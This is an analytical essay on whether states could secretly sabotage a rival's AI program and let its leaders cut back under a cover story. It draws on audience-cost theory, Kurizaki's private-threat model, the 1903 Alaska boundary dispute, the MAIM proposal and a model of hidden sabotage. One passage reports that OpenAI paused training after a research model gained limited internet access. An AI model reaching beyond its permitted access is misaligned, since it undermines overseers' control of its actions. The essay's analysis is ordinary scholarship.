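# Face-Saving Compliance with Unacknowledged Coercion to Limit an AI Program

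## What unacknowledged coercion is, and why it matters for AI programs

Unacknowledged coercion is pressure that one government puts on another while denying, or never claiming, responsibility for it. Coercion means using threats or harm to make another government change what it does, as opposed to destroying its means of doing it. For example, a state that wrecks a rival's laboratory has coerced the rival only if the rival's leaders then decide not to rebuild. The government applying the pressure is the coercing state, and the government whose program it wants to limit is the target.

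Unacknowledged coercion is coercion that the state behind it does not admit to. Silence may weaken a threat, since threats normally work because the target understands them, but it may also make it easier for the target's leaders to give in without their own public seeing it. If nobody has publicly demanded anything, leaders can do what the coercing state wants and give a public reason that does not mention pressure, such as cost, safety or an engineering problem. This is called face-saving compliance. The result is a quiet concession, meaning a cutback that the target does not announce as a commitment to anyone, or announces under another explanation. It is unclear whether this freedom makes leaders more likely to comply, or whether an unannounced concession will last. No publicly known case involves an AI program, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear and military disputes.

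### Covert, clandestine and deniable

An act is covert if people notice it but whoever carried it out hides or denies responsibility, and clandestine if nobody notices it as an attack. In *A Matter of Trust*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Warner (2019) finds roughly this distinction implied in American law. A statute for fiscal year 1991 defines covert action as activity abroad in which the US role is "not intended to be apparent or acknowledged publicly".

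That wording conflates whether an act is apparent with whether it is acknowledged. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) points out that an act can be apparent and still unacknowledged. British officials saw this in 1964, when their secret wars in Yemen and Indonesia were not very secret. President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about the Yemen operation to send the people running it a Christmas card. The officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's involvement and ideally nobody would suspect it, from "deniable" ones, which ministers thought they could get away with denying in Parliament or at the United Nations despite respectable evidence against them. Deniability in this sense is the political room to deny an act, and it can survive even when most observers know the truth.

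Cormac and Aldrich argue that covert action often depends on the target knowing who is behind it, because otherwise it could not coerce. Sometimes both sides then keep the secret. Warner, drawing on the political scientist Austin Carson, describes how outside powers in the Korean, Vietnamese and Afghan wars knew about each other's hidden roles and chose not to publicize them. This spared governments pressure from their own hawks and left them room to bargain. These cases are good evidence that rivals can cooperate in a pretense, but weaker evidence about concessions, since the silence mainly kept the fighting from spreading.

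### Audience costs

An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers at home, from the public or from rival elites, for backing down or breaking a public commitment. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models an international crisis as a war of attrition in which two leaders can each attack, back down or escalate at every moment. The penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on, which lets each leader learn whether the other would rather fight than settle. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and observable differences in military strength have no direct effect on who gives way once the crisis has begun. Fearon expected democracies to have the advantage in such crises.

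*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, a 2018 article, describes two ongoing disputes, over whether audience costs exist and over how anyone would know. These costs may not be limited to democracies. An autocrat has no voters to fear but may well have generals or party colleagues who can unite against a leader who looks weak.

Fearon's account concerns public confrontations. When the pressure is secret, leaders have no public position to abandon, so giving way might harm them much less. The political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki later developed a formal model of this idea.

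### Who knows what

How much cover a leader has depends on who knows about the attack. In a claimed attack, the coercing state admits what it did. In an unclaimed attack, it stays silent or denies the act, but the target's leaders know it was responsible. In an unrecognized attack, the target mistakes the damage for an accident or a technical failure.

| | Target's leaders | Rival elites | Public | Other states |
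|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claimed attack** | Know who did it | Know | Knows | Know |
| **Unclaimed attack** | Know who did it | Some know from briefings; others suspect | Sees setbacks and hears rumors, but has no admission to go on | Those with good intelligence may know; the rest guess |
| **Unrecognized attack** | See only technical failures | See only technical failures, and may blame the leaders | Hears of failures, if it hears anything | Usually know nothing |

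After a claimed attack, leaders can still give technical reasons for a cutback, but few people will believe them. After an unrecognized attack, leaders who cite technical problems are sincere, and they have no need to save face because nobody thinks they have yielded to anyone. Such an attack fits the definition of coercion even though the target perceives no threat, because the harm still changes what the government chooses to do. It works by misleading leaders about their own program.

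Face-saving compliance therefore applies mainly to unclaimed attacks, where leaders know about the pressure but much of their audience does not. Even then, denial probably protects leaders better from voters than from colleagues, which is a problem if those colleagues can remove them. A defense minister who has read the same intelligence as the head of government will not believe that the program was limited to save money, and can leak the real reason.

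Real cases will be less clear-cut than those in the table. Leaders may suspect sabotage without being sure of it, or be sure of it but not of who did it. A case can also move from one of the table's situations to another after the target has yielded. Warner observes that the need for secrecy in covert action fades once the mission is accomplished. Robert Gates, as director of central intelligence, publicly acknowledged several American covert actions within weeks of the Soviet Union's collapse. A leader who uses the coercing state's denial to hide having yielded is therefore relying on that state to keep denying its role, possibly long after it has any reason to.

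### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

The question arises for AI largely because of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. It considers what happens if one state races to build superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that keeps control of the system may be able to dominate its rivals, and one that loses control endangers everyone. Because either outcome threatens other states' survival, the paper argues, they will disable the project before it is finished, and a government that foresees this should hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured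 destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

Their ladder of escalation begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, which they liken to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. The higher rungs are overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers or their power plants, and finally broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

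Covert sabotage is the form of escalation that matters for unacknowledged coercion, and AI programs may be unusually well suited to it as targets. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training a large model are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which gives a saboteur cover. They also expect some such attacks to cause minimal diplomatic fallout. Yet they want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. These aims are in tension. A state can advertise its general willingness to sabotage and deny each act, but an attack that nobody could misread will be hard to pass off as bad luck.

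In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat would work, because most of the features that make nuclear deterrence hold are missing or doubtful for AI. These features include an unmistakable red line, attacks that are visible and attributable, and retaliation that very likely succeeds. They also warn that if the United States acknowledged a Chinese threat of this kind and negotiated on that basis, opponents might portray the government as weak and giving in to blackmail, which could block even a wise settlement. This backlash depends on the threat being acknowledged, so an unacknowledged threat might avoid it.

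*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises two other objections: outsiders cannot reliably monitor the proposed red line of fully automated AI research, and sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted project look likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the project. If sabotage only causes delay, denial is weak, and an effective threat would have to rely on punishment, with a much higher risk of escalation. In tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He concedes that this is a limited sample. But if he is right about delay, sabotage alone will not limit an AI program, and the result depends on what the target's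 leaders decide to do after the failures it causes.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is a form of preemption and that critics wrongly hold it to the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it never learns who the saboteur was. If communication has otherwise failed, they say, early escalation itself signals that the government has crossed a line. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues object that a state has little reason to halt its own project, because it loses about as much by halting as by being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pressure can still slow a determined rival and steer it toward less dangerous methods. That seems right for partial cutbacks, since a government asked to give up only the riskiest part of its program keeps the rest and may lose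 more if it is sabotaged.

A country may have reasons to limit its AI program even without being threatened. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A leader who accepted that argument and had also been under secret pressure would have both an honest and a hidden reason for a cutback, and outsiders might be unable to tell which had influenced the decision.

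### Attacks on AI infrastructure up to December 2026

Public reporting up to early December 2026 does not appear to contain a clear case, admitted or alleged, of one state secretly sabotaging another's AI training project. The best-known attacks on data centers were open. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, reported that the outages affected banking and payments. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, a data center standards body, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

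IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced strikes in Dubai and Bahrain on April 2, two days after threatening 18 American companies. In July the Guards said they had destroyed the central infrastructure of an Amazon site in Bahrain, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page. Besides denying what outsiders can plainly see, governments can evidently claim damage that outsiders can't confirm. Iran does not seem to have been pressing anyone to shrink an AI project. It was hitting commercial cloud services in the middle of a war, and it called the July strike retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction.

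The quieter incidents don't closely match unacknowledged coercion either. The Center for AI Safety's *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill*, a 2026 newsletter, describes a wave of attacks on the AI industry's software suppliers. Google's threat researchers attributed one of the largest to hackers linked to North Korea. Those attackers stole data and planted backdoors, which is quite different from sabotaging a rival's training project to change its policy. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 report predicting that delivery times for Chinese-made data center components would "start to lengthen mysteriously" as China diverted parts to its own facilities. Such pressure would be almost indistinguishable from an ordinary supply problem, but this was a forecast. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns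 that data centers are increasingly lucrative targets for sabotage, but does not establish that a secret campaign is under way.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence of how often this happens, because victims may not realize they were attacked, or may prefer not to report an attack that no one has claimed.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a government is running its largest AI training project yet. In the spring, a rival state's ambassador privately tells the foreign minister that the rival considers the project dangerous and wants it scaled back. The government refuses. Over the summer, training stops for reasons nobody can explain, and the models the project does produce are worse than the engineers had forecast. The rival says nothing more. By the fall, the cabinet has to decide whether to shrink the project, and what to say if it does.

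The ambassador's visit matters because the cabinet learns from it what the rival wants, but it does not prove that the rival caused the failures. If the intelligence services can show that the rival caused them, they are an unclaimed attack. If the rival caused them but the cabinet blames its own engineers, the attack is unrecognized. There may also have been no attack, only accidents that happened to help the rival.

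The cabinet could accuse the rival openly, but it would then be in the kind of public confrontation Fearon described, where it would be penalized for backing down later. Or it could halve the project and announce a safety review, a redesign, or a tighter budget. If it knows about the sabotage, any of these responses would be face-saving compliance, even if the safety concerns or budget problems were real.

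The rival then has to work out what it has gained, since the chips may still be in the building. The restart time is how long the government would need to restore the activity it gave up, and the detection lag is how long the rival would need to notice that the activity had resumed. If the restart time is short and the detection lag is long, the project could be back at full size well before the rival found out. The obvious remedy is verification, meaning checks by agreed or independent means that the cutback has happened and continues. But a cabinet that has just told its public that the decision was purely about the budget will have some trouble explaining why foreign inspectors are needed.

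## The view that deniability lets leaders give way

A government that gives in to a threat loses whatever the other side wanted, and its leaders look weak. Deniability doesn't reduce the loss, but it may spare the leaders most of the embarrassment. If so, a cabinet should be more willing to shrink its AI project after a rival secretly sabotages it than after a rival demands the same cut on television.

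The best-developed version of this argument is about private threats, which differ somewhat from unacknowledged sabotage. It has to be extended to cover the AI case, and most of the doubts are about that extension.

### Kurizaki's model of private threats

Governments often threaten each other in private, which is hard to explain with audience-cost theory. If a threat is credible because the leader who made it will suffer for abandoning it, then leaders who mean what they say should say it in public, and a private threat may well be a bluff. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, explains private threats by pointing out that the threatened government also has a domestic audience and also suffers for backing down.

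The game has two governments, a challenger and a target. The challenger can leave things as they are, threaten the target privately, or threaten it publicly. If threatened, the target gives way or resists, and if it resists, the challenger has to fight or back down. Neither government knows exactly how much the other is prepared to suffer in a war. A challenger that backs down incurs an audience cost only if its threat was public, and the same is true of a target that gives way.

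A challenger that has threatened publicly and met resistance must either fight or be humiliated, so some governments that would otherwise have backed down will fight. The target knows this and takes the threat seriously. A challenger that has threatened privately can back down without humiliation. If targets always gave in to private threats, even challengers with no intention of fighting would make them, and targets would stop believing them. A private threat can therefore be only partly credible.

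When the target makes its choice, however, secrecy works in the challenger's favor. Let V be the value to the target of what it would give up, A the audience cost of giving it up, L the harm it suffers if the challenger carries out the threat, and p the probability it assigns to that. In a simplified version of the decision, the target gives way when

p × L > V + A

If the target is certain that a public threat is real, p is 1, and it gives way when L is greater than V + A. If the threat is private, A drops out, and the target gives way when L is greater than V ÷ p. These thresholds are equal when p = V ÷ (V + A), so the higher the audience cost, the less credible a private threat needs to be to work as well as the public one. If V is 50 and A is 30, for example, both thresholds are 80 when the target thinks the private threat has a 62.5% chance of being real.

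This is much cruder than Kurizaki's game, where credibility depends on how often challengers bluff, but it captures his main result that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. Secrecy also reduces the risk of a war that neither side wants. A public threat can push leaders who would have yielded quietly to go to war to survive politically, and it makes backing down harder for the challenger.

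Private threats may be more credible than they are in the model. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to find out what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Private statements affected American assessments more than public statements did, and the public ones were noisier. Soviet actions mattered more than either. The study covers only one crisis, from the American side, but its result is evidence against the view that leaders have to go public to be taken seriously.

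The assumption that audiences punish leaders for backing down is less secure. Wu (2017), in *Bargaining in Public*, points out that citizens are the ones who suffer in a war, so it is unclear why they should always want their leaders to carry out a threat. Barack Obama warned Syria in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, and called off a military strike a year later. He faced some criticism, but Congress had no interest in authorizing an attack. Obama made a threat rather than yielding to one, so the case doesn't bear directly on targets. Still, if audiences are generally this forgiving, A is small and secrecy protects leaders from very little.

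On the other hand, leaders often act as if publicity would hurt them. In September 1970 the Nixon administration discovered that the Soviet Union was building a submarine support base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. Some of the story leaked, but officials were told not to confirm it to the press, and Henry Kissinger played down the crisis. The two governments reached an agreement. In Wu's own model, leaders who are highly accountable to their citizens lower the publicity of a crisis, while moderately accountable ones raise it. Keeping Cienfuegos quiet presumably also made it easier for the Soviet leadership to settle, since they did not have to retreat publicly.

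### The Alaska boundary dispute

Kurizaki's own example is the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada, which the United States won in 1903. An 1825 treaty between Britain and Russia had described the boundary vaguely, but few people minded until the Klondike gold rush of the late 1890s, after which Canada claimed a stretch of coast with access to deep water. Britain still conducted Canada's foreign policy, so the United States had to get the British government to give way.

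In January 1903 the two sides agreed to put the question to six "impartial jurists", three appointed by each government. President Theodore Roosevelt chose his secretary of war, Elihu Root, and two senators, one of whom, Henry Cabot Lodge, had already spoken publicly against the Canadian claim. Adams (2002), in *Our Brothers Across the Ocean?*, a doctoral thesis based largely on British archives, describes the outrage that followed in Canada and the dismay in London. With three loyal Americans on the tribunal, the United States could not lose, but it could win only if the one British member, Lord Chief Justice Alverstone, voted against his two Canadian colleagues.

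Roosevelt applied pressure discreetly. In March 1902 he had sent troops to the disputed area, and they were to move "as quietly and unostentatiously as possible", according to Milestone Documents' *Letter to Oliver Wendell Holmes*, a commentary on his diplomacy. On July 25, 1903, he wrote to Holmes, a Supreme Court justice who knew the British colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain. In *Letter to Oliver Wendell Holmes* (1903), Roosevelt promised that if the tribunal failed, there would be no further arbitration, and he would probably need authority from Congress to run the boundary where the United States said it was. Holmes could show Chamberlain what the letter said, provided he did it "privately and unofficially". Roosevelt seems to have meant what he wrote, because that September, in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to John Hay* (1903), he told his secretary of state that he was willing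 to end the negotiations and seize the territory.

In the letter to Holmes, Roosevelt also said there was room for argument about some islands in the mouth of the Portland Channel and about parts of the mountain line, and that he wanted a peaceful settlement "with due regard to England's dignity". Milestone Documents interprets this as Roosevelt pointing out where he could yield, to make a British retreat less awkward.

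Chamberlain was annoyed and told Prime Minister Arthur Balfour that friendship was impossible if one side agreed to arbitration while planning to ignore a result it disliked. He also suggested letting Alverstone know. On October 14, with the tribunal deadlocked, the American ambassador repeated Roosevelt's warning to the foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne. The same day, Balfour's private secretary impressed on Alverstone how badly the government needed a settlement. Alverstone was still insisting on a narrow American strip of coast, but the next day he told Root he would make every effort to reach an award, and on October 16 he accepted a line the Americans had drawn. Adams found no conclusive evidence that Lansdowne met Alverstone on the 14th, but Lansdowne did speak to him soon afterward and told Balfour he had made no secret of what the government wanted.

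The award, announced on October 20, gave the United States the coastal strip and two small islands, and gave Canada the two larger islands. The British government could describe this as the decision of a court. Lansdowne had assured the American ambassador that Alverstone was not "riding to orders", and in February 1904 he told the House of Lords that nobody had seriously expected to win every point and that the lost islands had no strategic value. Even Hay, who was well placed to know otherwise, wrote privately that he had been right to trust the honor and conscience of an English judge. But Roosevelt told his son that Britain's understanding of what would follow a disagreement had probably been decisive.

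The Canadians were not fooled. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alaska Boundary Dispute*, their two members of the tribunal refused to sign the award, and a wave of anti-British feeling followed. One of them, Allen Aylesworth, published a protest in *The Times* saying that Alverstone had not decided the case on judicial grounds. Alverstone wanted to answer, but Lansdowne talked him out of it, and in December the ministers concerned agreed to make no official reply.

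This case illustrates Kurizaki's argument about as well as any in history is likely to. The threat was private, it frightened its targets, and they had a respectable public explanation for giving way. It's less clear that they needed the explanation, because Parliament and the British press had welcomed the treaty that set up the tribunal and had taken little notice of the Canadian claims. Conceding openly might have done ministers only modest political damage at home, although bowing to an ultimatum would surely have looked worse than losing in court. Part of the result probably also reflected sincere agreement, since Alverstone had accepted the American argument about the coastal inlets, the most important issue, before the final push in October.

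The people who had been in the room and the people who had lost the territory didn't believe the story either. This did little damage in London because neither group could remove the British government. But when a cabinet shrinks its own AI program, colleagues who don't believe its story can remove it from office.

Another difference is that the Alaskan concession was public. The pressure was secret, but a binding legal decision set the boundary, and anyone could find it on a map. Nobody had to wonder whether Britain would quietly take the concession back, as a rival might with an AI project that could restart in a few weeks.

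### A worked example

The table applies the same inequality to the cabinet whose rival wants its AI project halved. The numbers are invented, and the example is simplified. In the "vulnerable cabinet" column, the public would be furious at a surrender, and the intelligence services are fairly sure the rival caused the summer's failures. In the "secure cabinet" column, the public is calmer, and the failures could easily have been accidents.

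| | Vulnerable cabinet | Secure cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the rival attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Value of half the project | 50 | 50 |
| Open demand: chance of attack | 75% | 75% |
| Open demand: audience cost of yielding | 30 | 15 |
| **Response to an open demand** | 75 is less than 80, so it refuses | 75 is more than 65, so it complies |
| Secret pressure: chance of attack | 60% | 45% |
| Secret pressure: audience cost of yielding | 5 | 5 |
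| **Response to secret pressure** | 60 is more than 55, so it complies | 45 is less than 55, so it refuses |

Against the vulnerable cabinet, secrecy lowers the expected harm by 15 but lowers the audience cost by 25, so the rival does better by keeping quiet. Against the secure cabinet, secrecy lowers the expected harm by 30 and the audience cost by only 10, so the rival would have done better to make its demand openly. In general, secrecy helps the coercing state when it reduces the embarrassment to the target's leaders by more than it reduces the threat's credibility.

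The audience cost of yielding secretly is 5 rather than zero because a few colleagues will have read the intelligence. If those colleagues could raise it to 10, the vulnerable cabinet would refuse too. Secret pressure should therefore work best on leaders who fear the public but control their inner circle.

Also, only the harm that complying would prevent counts in favor of complying. A cabinet that expects the sabotage to continue even if it complies has no reason to give up anything, however easily it could excuse doing so.

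### From private threats to unclaimed attacks

In his letter, Roosevelt said what he wanted and what he would do otherwise. Unclaimed sabotage communicates neither, which is why the hypothetical case began with an ambassador's visit. But a government that has wrecked one training run has shown that it is able and willing to do so, and the Berlin documents suggest that officials learn more from what an adversary does than from what it says. If the target is confident about who did it, an unclaimed attack may be more convincing than a private letter.

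An attack might also make yielding harder, because governments do not like to be seen giving in after someone has hit them. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that being forced to do something is more humiliating than being deterred from doing it. A government deterred from an invasion can say it never planned one, but a government forced to dismantle something will struggle to persuade anyone that it was going to do so anyway. Leaders who are forced to shrink an existing AI program therefore need a cover story more than if they had decided not to start the program.

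Whether an attack humiliates the target's leaders depends on whether it counts as a challenge. In *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999), the political scientist Barry O'Neill treats a challenge as a social act, which works because the parties and the onlookers all understand that the target must respond or lose honor. An unclaimed attack lacks much of this shared understanding. The leaders may know who did it and be furious, but because the attacker denies it, onlookers aren't waiting to see how they respond.

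Deniability also requires some cooperation from the target, which could always go public. Carson (2015), in *Facing Off and Saving Face*, explains why it may prefer not to. He draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people help one another through embarrassing situations. Carson argues that when the danger of unintended escalation is acute, major powers conceal foreign involvement in a war. This creates a "backstage" where they can exceed the war's limits without a public outcry forcing them to go further. In Korea, Soviet pilots secretly fought Western air forces and both sides kept quiet about it, which Carson calls tacit collusion. A saboteur and its victim might have similar reasons for silence, since publicity could force the victim's leaders into retaliation that neither side wants.

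Secrecy makes it easier for leaders to yield, but it also makes it easier for them to hit back, and the Soviet pilots kept flying. A cabinet freed from public pressure to retaliate can secretly shrink its own project or secretly sabotage its rival's. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis described, the players tended to choose sabotage.

There is probably also a limit to how much a victim will overlook. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson 2024) models two states, each with an intelligence officer, who decides how aggressively to spy, and an executive, who decides how to respond to the other side's spying. The more aggressive the spying, the more likely the other executive is to discover it. An executive who discovers spying can ignore it, which lets both states go on spying, or act on it, which ends the arrangement. In equilibrium, executives tolerate spying below a tacit threshold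 and act when it exceeds that. The threshold is easier to maintain when the states have more to gain from good relations, so bin Oslan and Johnson expect friends to keep each other's secrets more often than enemies do. They also find that pressure from an executive's own audience makes escalation harder to avoid.

The model is about espionage, but if it also applies to sabotage, the coercing state has a problem. The attack has to be serious enough to make a government reconsider its largest AI project, but minor enough for that government to pretend it didn't happen, and few attacks may be both. Two states racing to build superintelligence are also unlikely to meet the friendship condition. In the 1903 case, Britain wanted American goodwill so badly that it would have overlooked a great deal.

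*Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy, 2026) describes something very close to unacknowledged coercion in a current conflict. It defines tacit coercion as covert and plausibly deniable attacks, below the threshold of war, that signal an adversary to adjust its behavior discreetly. The examples include Russia's sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic and its covert cyber operations. Because Moscow officially denies these attacks, it can warn Western governments without starting an open conflict, and they can give way without being seen to, which Troitskiy calls "inconspicuous compliance". This is the same idea as face-saving compliance, which at least suggests that the idea isn't unique to theorists of AI.

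Troitskiy writes that Western policymakers may play the incidents down in public while recognizing the pattern in private, but he does not recommend this. He warns that relying too much on ambiguity and easy exits could make such attacks seem normal and encourage more of them. The simple inequality leaves out this effect. A cabinet that yields quietly avoids an audience cost this year, but it also teaches its rival that sabotage works and that nobody will make a fuss. If the cabinet expects another demand next year as a result, it should include that in its decision, and yielding may then not be worthwhile even with perfect secrecy. Deniability may still help, because yielding openly would teach the same lesson to the rival and to every other government.

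Quiet arrangements are also vulnerable to leaks. According to a Tufts University event report in which Troitskiy discusses the diplomacy over Ukraine, relying too heavily on secrecy can invite strategic leaking, "true or false". Once people suspect that governments give in to sabotage and hide it, an opposition leader can falsely accuse the cabinet of doing so whenever it trims the AI budget, and the cabinet will find the accusation hard to disprove.

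### What a government could say

A good cover story describes something that often happens without foreign pressure and is hard for outsiders to check. It also has to be plausible to people inside the state who know the relevant facts. At least five cover stories are available, but judging which would be believed involves some guesswork, since no government is known to have cut back an AI program because of secret sabotage.

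The most obvious explanation a leader could give is a safety pause. Developers have now publicly paused work for safety reasons, which makes this explanation much easier to believe than it would have been a few years ago. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was halting some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) then described a longer list of precautions and a second pause, from September 20 to October 1. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models during that period because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused both times because of problems with its own systems, not because of coercion, and training resumed.

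A government that used this explanation could be challenged by its safety researchers, who would know whether there had been an incident and whether it justified the response. Some might welcome the pause enough not to question it. People would also expect a pause to end. OpenAI's second one lasted eleven days, and a government still pausing after a year would need to cite a very alarming incident or give a different explanation.

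After an actual attack, the government could announce a disappointing training run, which would be true but would leave out the cause. Training is unpredictable, so outsiders would have little reason to suspect sabotage. Engineers would be harder to convince, because they would know that one bad run is normally a reason to fix the problem and try again, and they might ask why the cabinet wants to halve the project instead. Leaders would also be trading one embarrassment for another, since voters who never learn that the government yielded to a rival would hear that it wasted a fortune on a model that didn't work.

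A shortage of chips or electricity is a less embarrassing explanation, since leaders can blame suppliers, the weather or a previous government. Outsiders rarely know how many working chips a secret project has or how much power it could get. A coercing state that controls part of the supply chain could also make the shortage real, much as the report covered by TIME imagined China delaying data center components. But procurement officials know what has arrived, grid operators know how much power is available, and technicians can see the idle machines. The explanation also works only until the next shipment arrives.

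Announcing a shift of priorities avoids most of these problems. The government says it will spend less on training ever larger models and more on using existing ones in hospitals, factories or the army. Governments often change their minds about technology, and there is no incident, failed model or empty warehouse for a journalist to check. This is probably the explanation that would hold up longest in public. It is least convincing in the cabinet and the finance ministry, where people remember last month's priorities and who argued for them. A minister who had argued for the shift without success for two years might wonder why it was suddenly adopted in the week after an intelligence briefing.

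New regulation looks the least like surrender, because it applies to everyone and appears to be ordinary government business. It also has recent precedents. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026, that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This was not coerced either, and the plan was to regulate AI, not to build less of it. If a government did use a law to limit its own program, the officials who drafted it would know where the instruction came from, and legislators might notice that a supposedly general rule closely fit one project. Laws are also slow, so a cabinet under pressure would probably need one of the other explanations for the months before the rule took effect.

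The intelligence chiefs who told the cabinet about the sabotage would not believe any of these stories, but they might keep quiet out of loyalty or because exposing the cabinet would also expose their sources.

The public is more likely to believe all of these explanations when governments and companies often restrain themselves for ordinary reasons. The explanations can also mislead the coercing state. If a rival sabotages a project and the target then announces a safety pause, the rival can't easily tell whether the sabotage caused the pause or the target would have paused anyway. It may overestimate how effective sabotage is and try it again on a government that is less inclined to give way.

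## The view that leaders may give up because they think the project is failing

If leaders don't realize that their AI project was attacked, they have nothing to cover up. Their engineers report that training keeps failing, and the cabinet decides that the project is a bad investment. Its public explanation for the cutback is sincere, and no minister can leak the real reason because nobody in the government knows it.

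Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, explain how leaders could yield to pressure they haven't noticed if the coercing state also applies pressure that they do notice. The coercing state openly threatens sanctions unless the target abandons a project, and secretly makes the project look less promising than it is. This sabotage leads the target to think it would lose little by quitting to avoid the sanctions.

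### A model of hidden sabotage

In the model, a rival decides whether to threaten sanctions and whether to launch a hidden attack on the target's project. Some rivals can launch such attacks easily and others can't, and the target doesn't know which kind it faces. Before seeing any results, the target assigns probability p to its rival lacking the capability.

The project's true chance of success is b. The target can't observe b, but it sees test results and failure rates, which give it a signal. The signal equals b if there has been no attack and b ÷ (1 + γ) if there has been one, where γ measures how badly the attack distorts the results. When γ is 1, a project with a 60% chance of success looks like one with a 30% chance. The attack does no physical damage in the model, so the project is as likely to succeed as before. This isolates the effect of deception.

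Success is worth V to the target, and the sanctions cost it S. If it gives up, it gains nothing and avoids the sanctions. Continuing is worth bV − S, where b is the chance of success, so the target gives up when it thinks b is less than S ÷ V. Suppose the sanctions cost 30% of what success is worth. If hidden attacks are impossible, the signal is accurate, and the target abandons any project with less than a 30% chance of success.

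Now suppose that capable rivals attack and the others don't. When the target sees a signal θ, it thinks there is a probability p that θ is accurate and a probability 1 − p that the true chance is (1 + γ) times as high. It therefore estimates its chance of success as

θ × [p + (1 − p)(1 + γ)]

If p is 0.5 and γ is 1, the part in brackets is 1.5, and the target gives up when the signal is below 0.20. But an attacked project looks half as promising as it is, so the target abandons it if its true chance of success is below 0.40. The attack therefore makes the target give up projects with a true chance between 0.30 and 0.40, which it would have continued if there were no hidden attacks.

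| Target's belief that the rival lacks the capability (p) | It abandons an attacked project if the true chance is below | It abandons an unattacked project if the true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Near 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The attack works best on a target that thinks its rival is incapable of it. As p approaches 0, the target assumes that every signal is distorted and corrects for it, so the rival gains nothing from the attack. But stopping would leave the rival worse off, because the target would keep correcting for a distortion that was no longer there and would abandon only projects with a chance of success below 0.15. The rival therefore keeps spending resources on attacks that leave it no better off than if nobody could launch them.

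The right-hand column shows that rivals who don't attack are worse off because others might attack. If b is equally likely to take any value, the gains and losses cancel out. With p at 0.5, half of rivals face a cutoff of 0.40 and half face 0.20, for an average of 0.30. Hidden sabotage therefore helps the states that use it but doesn't make governments abandon more projects overall.

The model also works only if sanctions cost the rival little. Both kinds of rival have to threaten sanctions, because otherwise the target could tell from the threat which kind it faced. In this example, with p at 0.5 and all values of b equally likely, the less capable rival finds the threat worthwhile only if imposing sanctions costs it less than 2.5% of what it gains from stopping the project, and many real sanctions cost more than that.

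### When bad results arouse suspicion

Vićić and colleagues simplify the target's learning by having it use its original belief p to judge whether there was an attack, even after it has seen the signal. But bad results are evidence of sabotage. When γ is 1, an attack squeezes every signal into the lower half of the range, so any given signal in that half is twice as likely after an attack as without one. A target that initially thought an attack was 50% likely should raise that to two-thirds after seeing such a signal.

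This correction reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. When p is 0.5, the target abandons an attacked project if its true chance of success is below 0.36, compared with 0.40 in the original model. When p is 0.9, the cutoff falls from 0.55 to about 0.51.

The correction matters much more if the attack is severe, for example if it makes a project look ten times less likely to succeed. For that attack, the original model puts the cutoff at 0.55 when p is 0.5, so harsher attacks appear to work better. With full updating, the cutoff is only 0.33, because results that bad nearly always mean sabotage. A saboteur who wants the target to blame itself would therefore do better with moderate damage.

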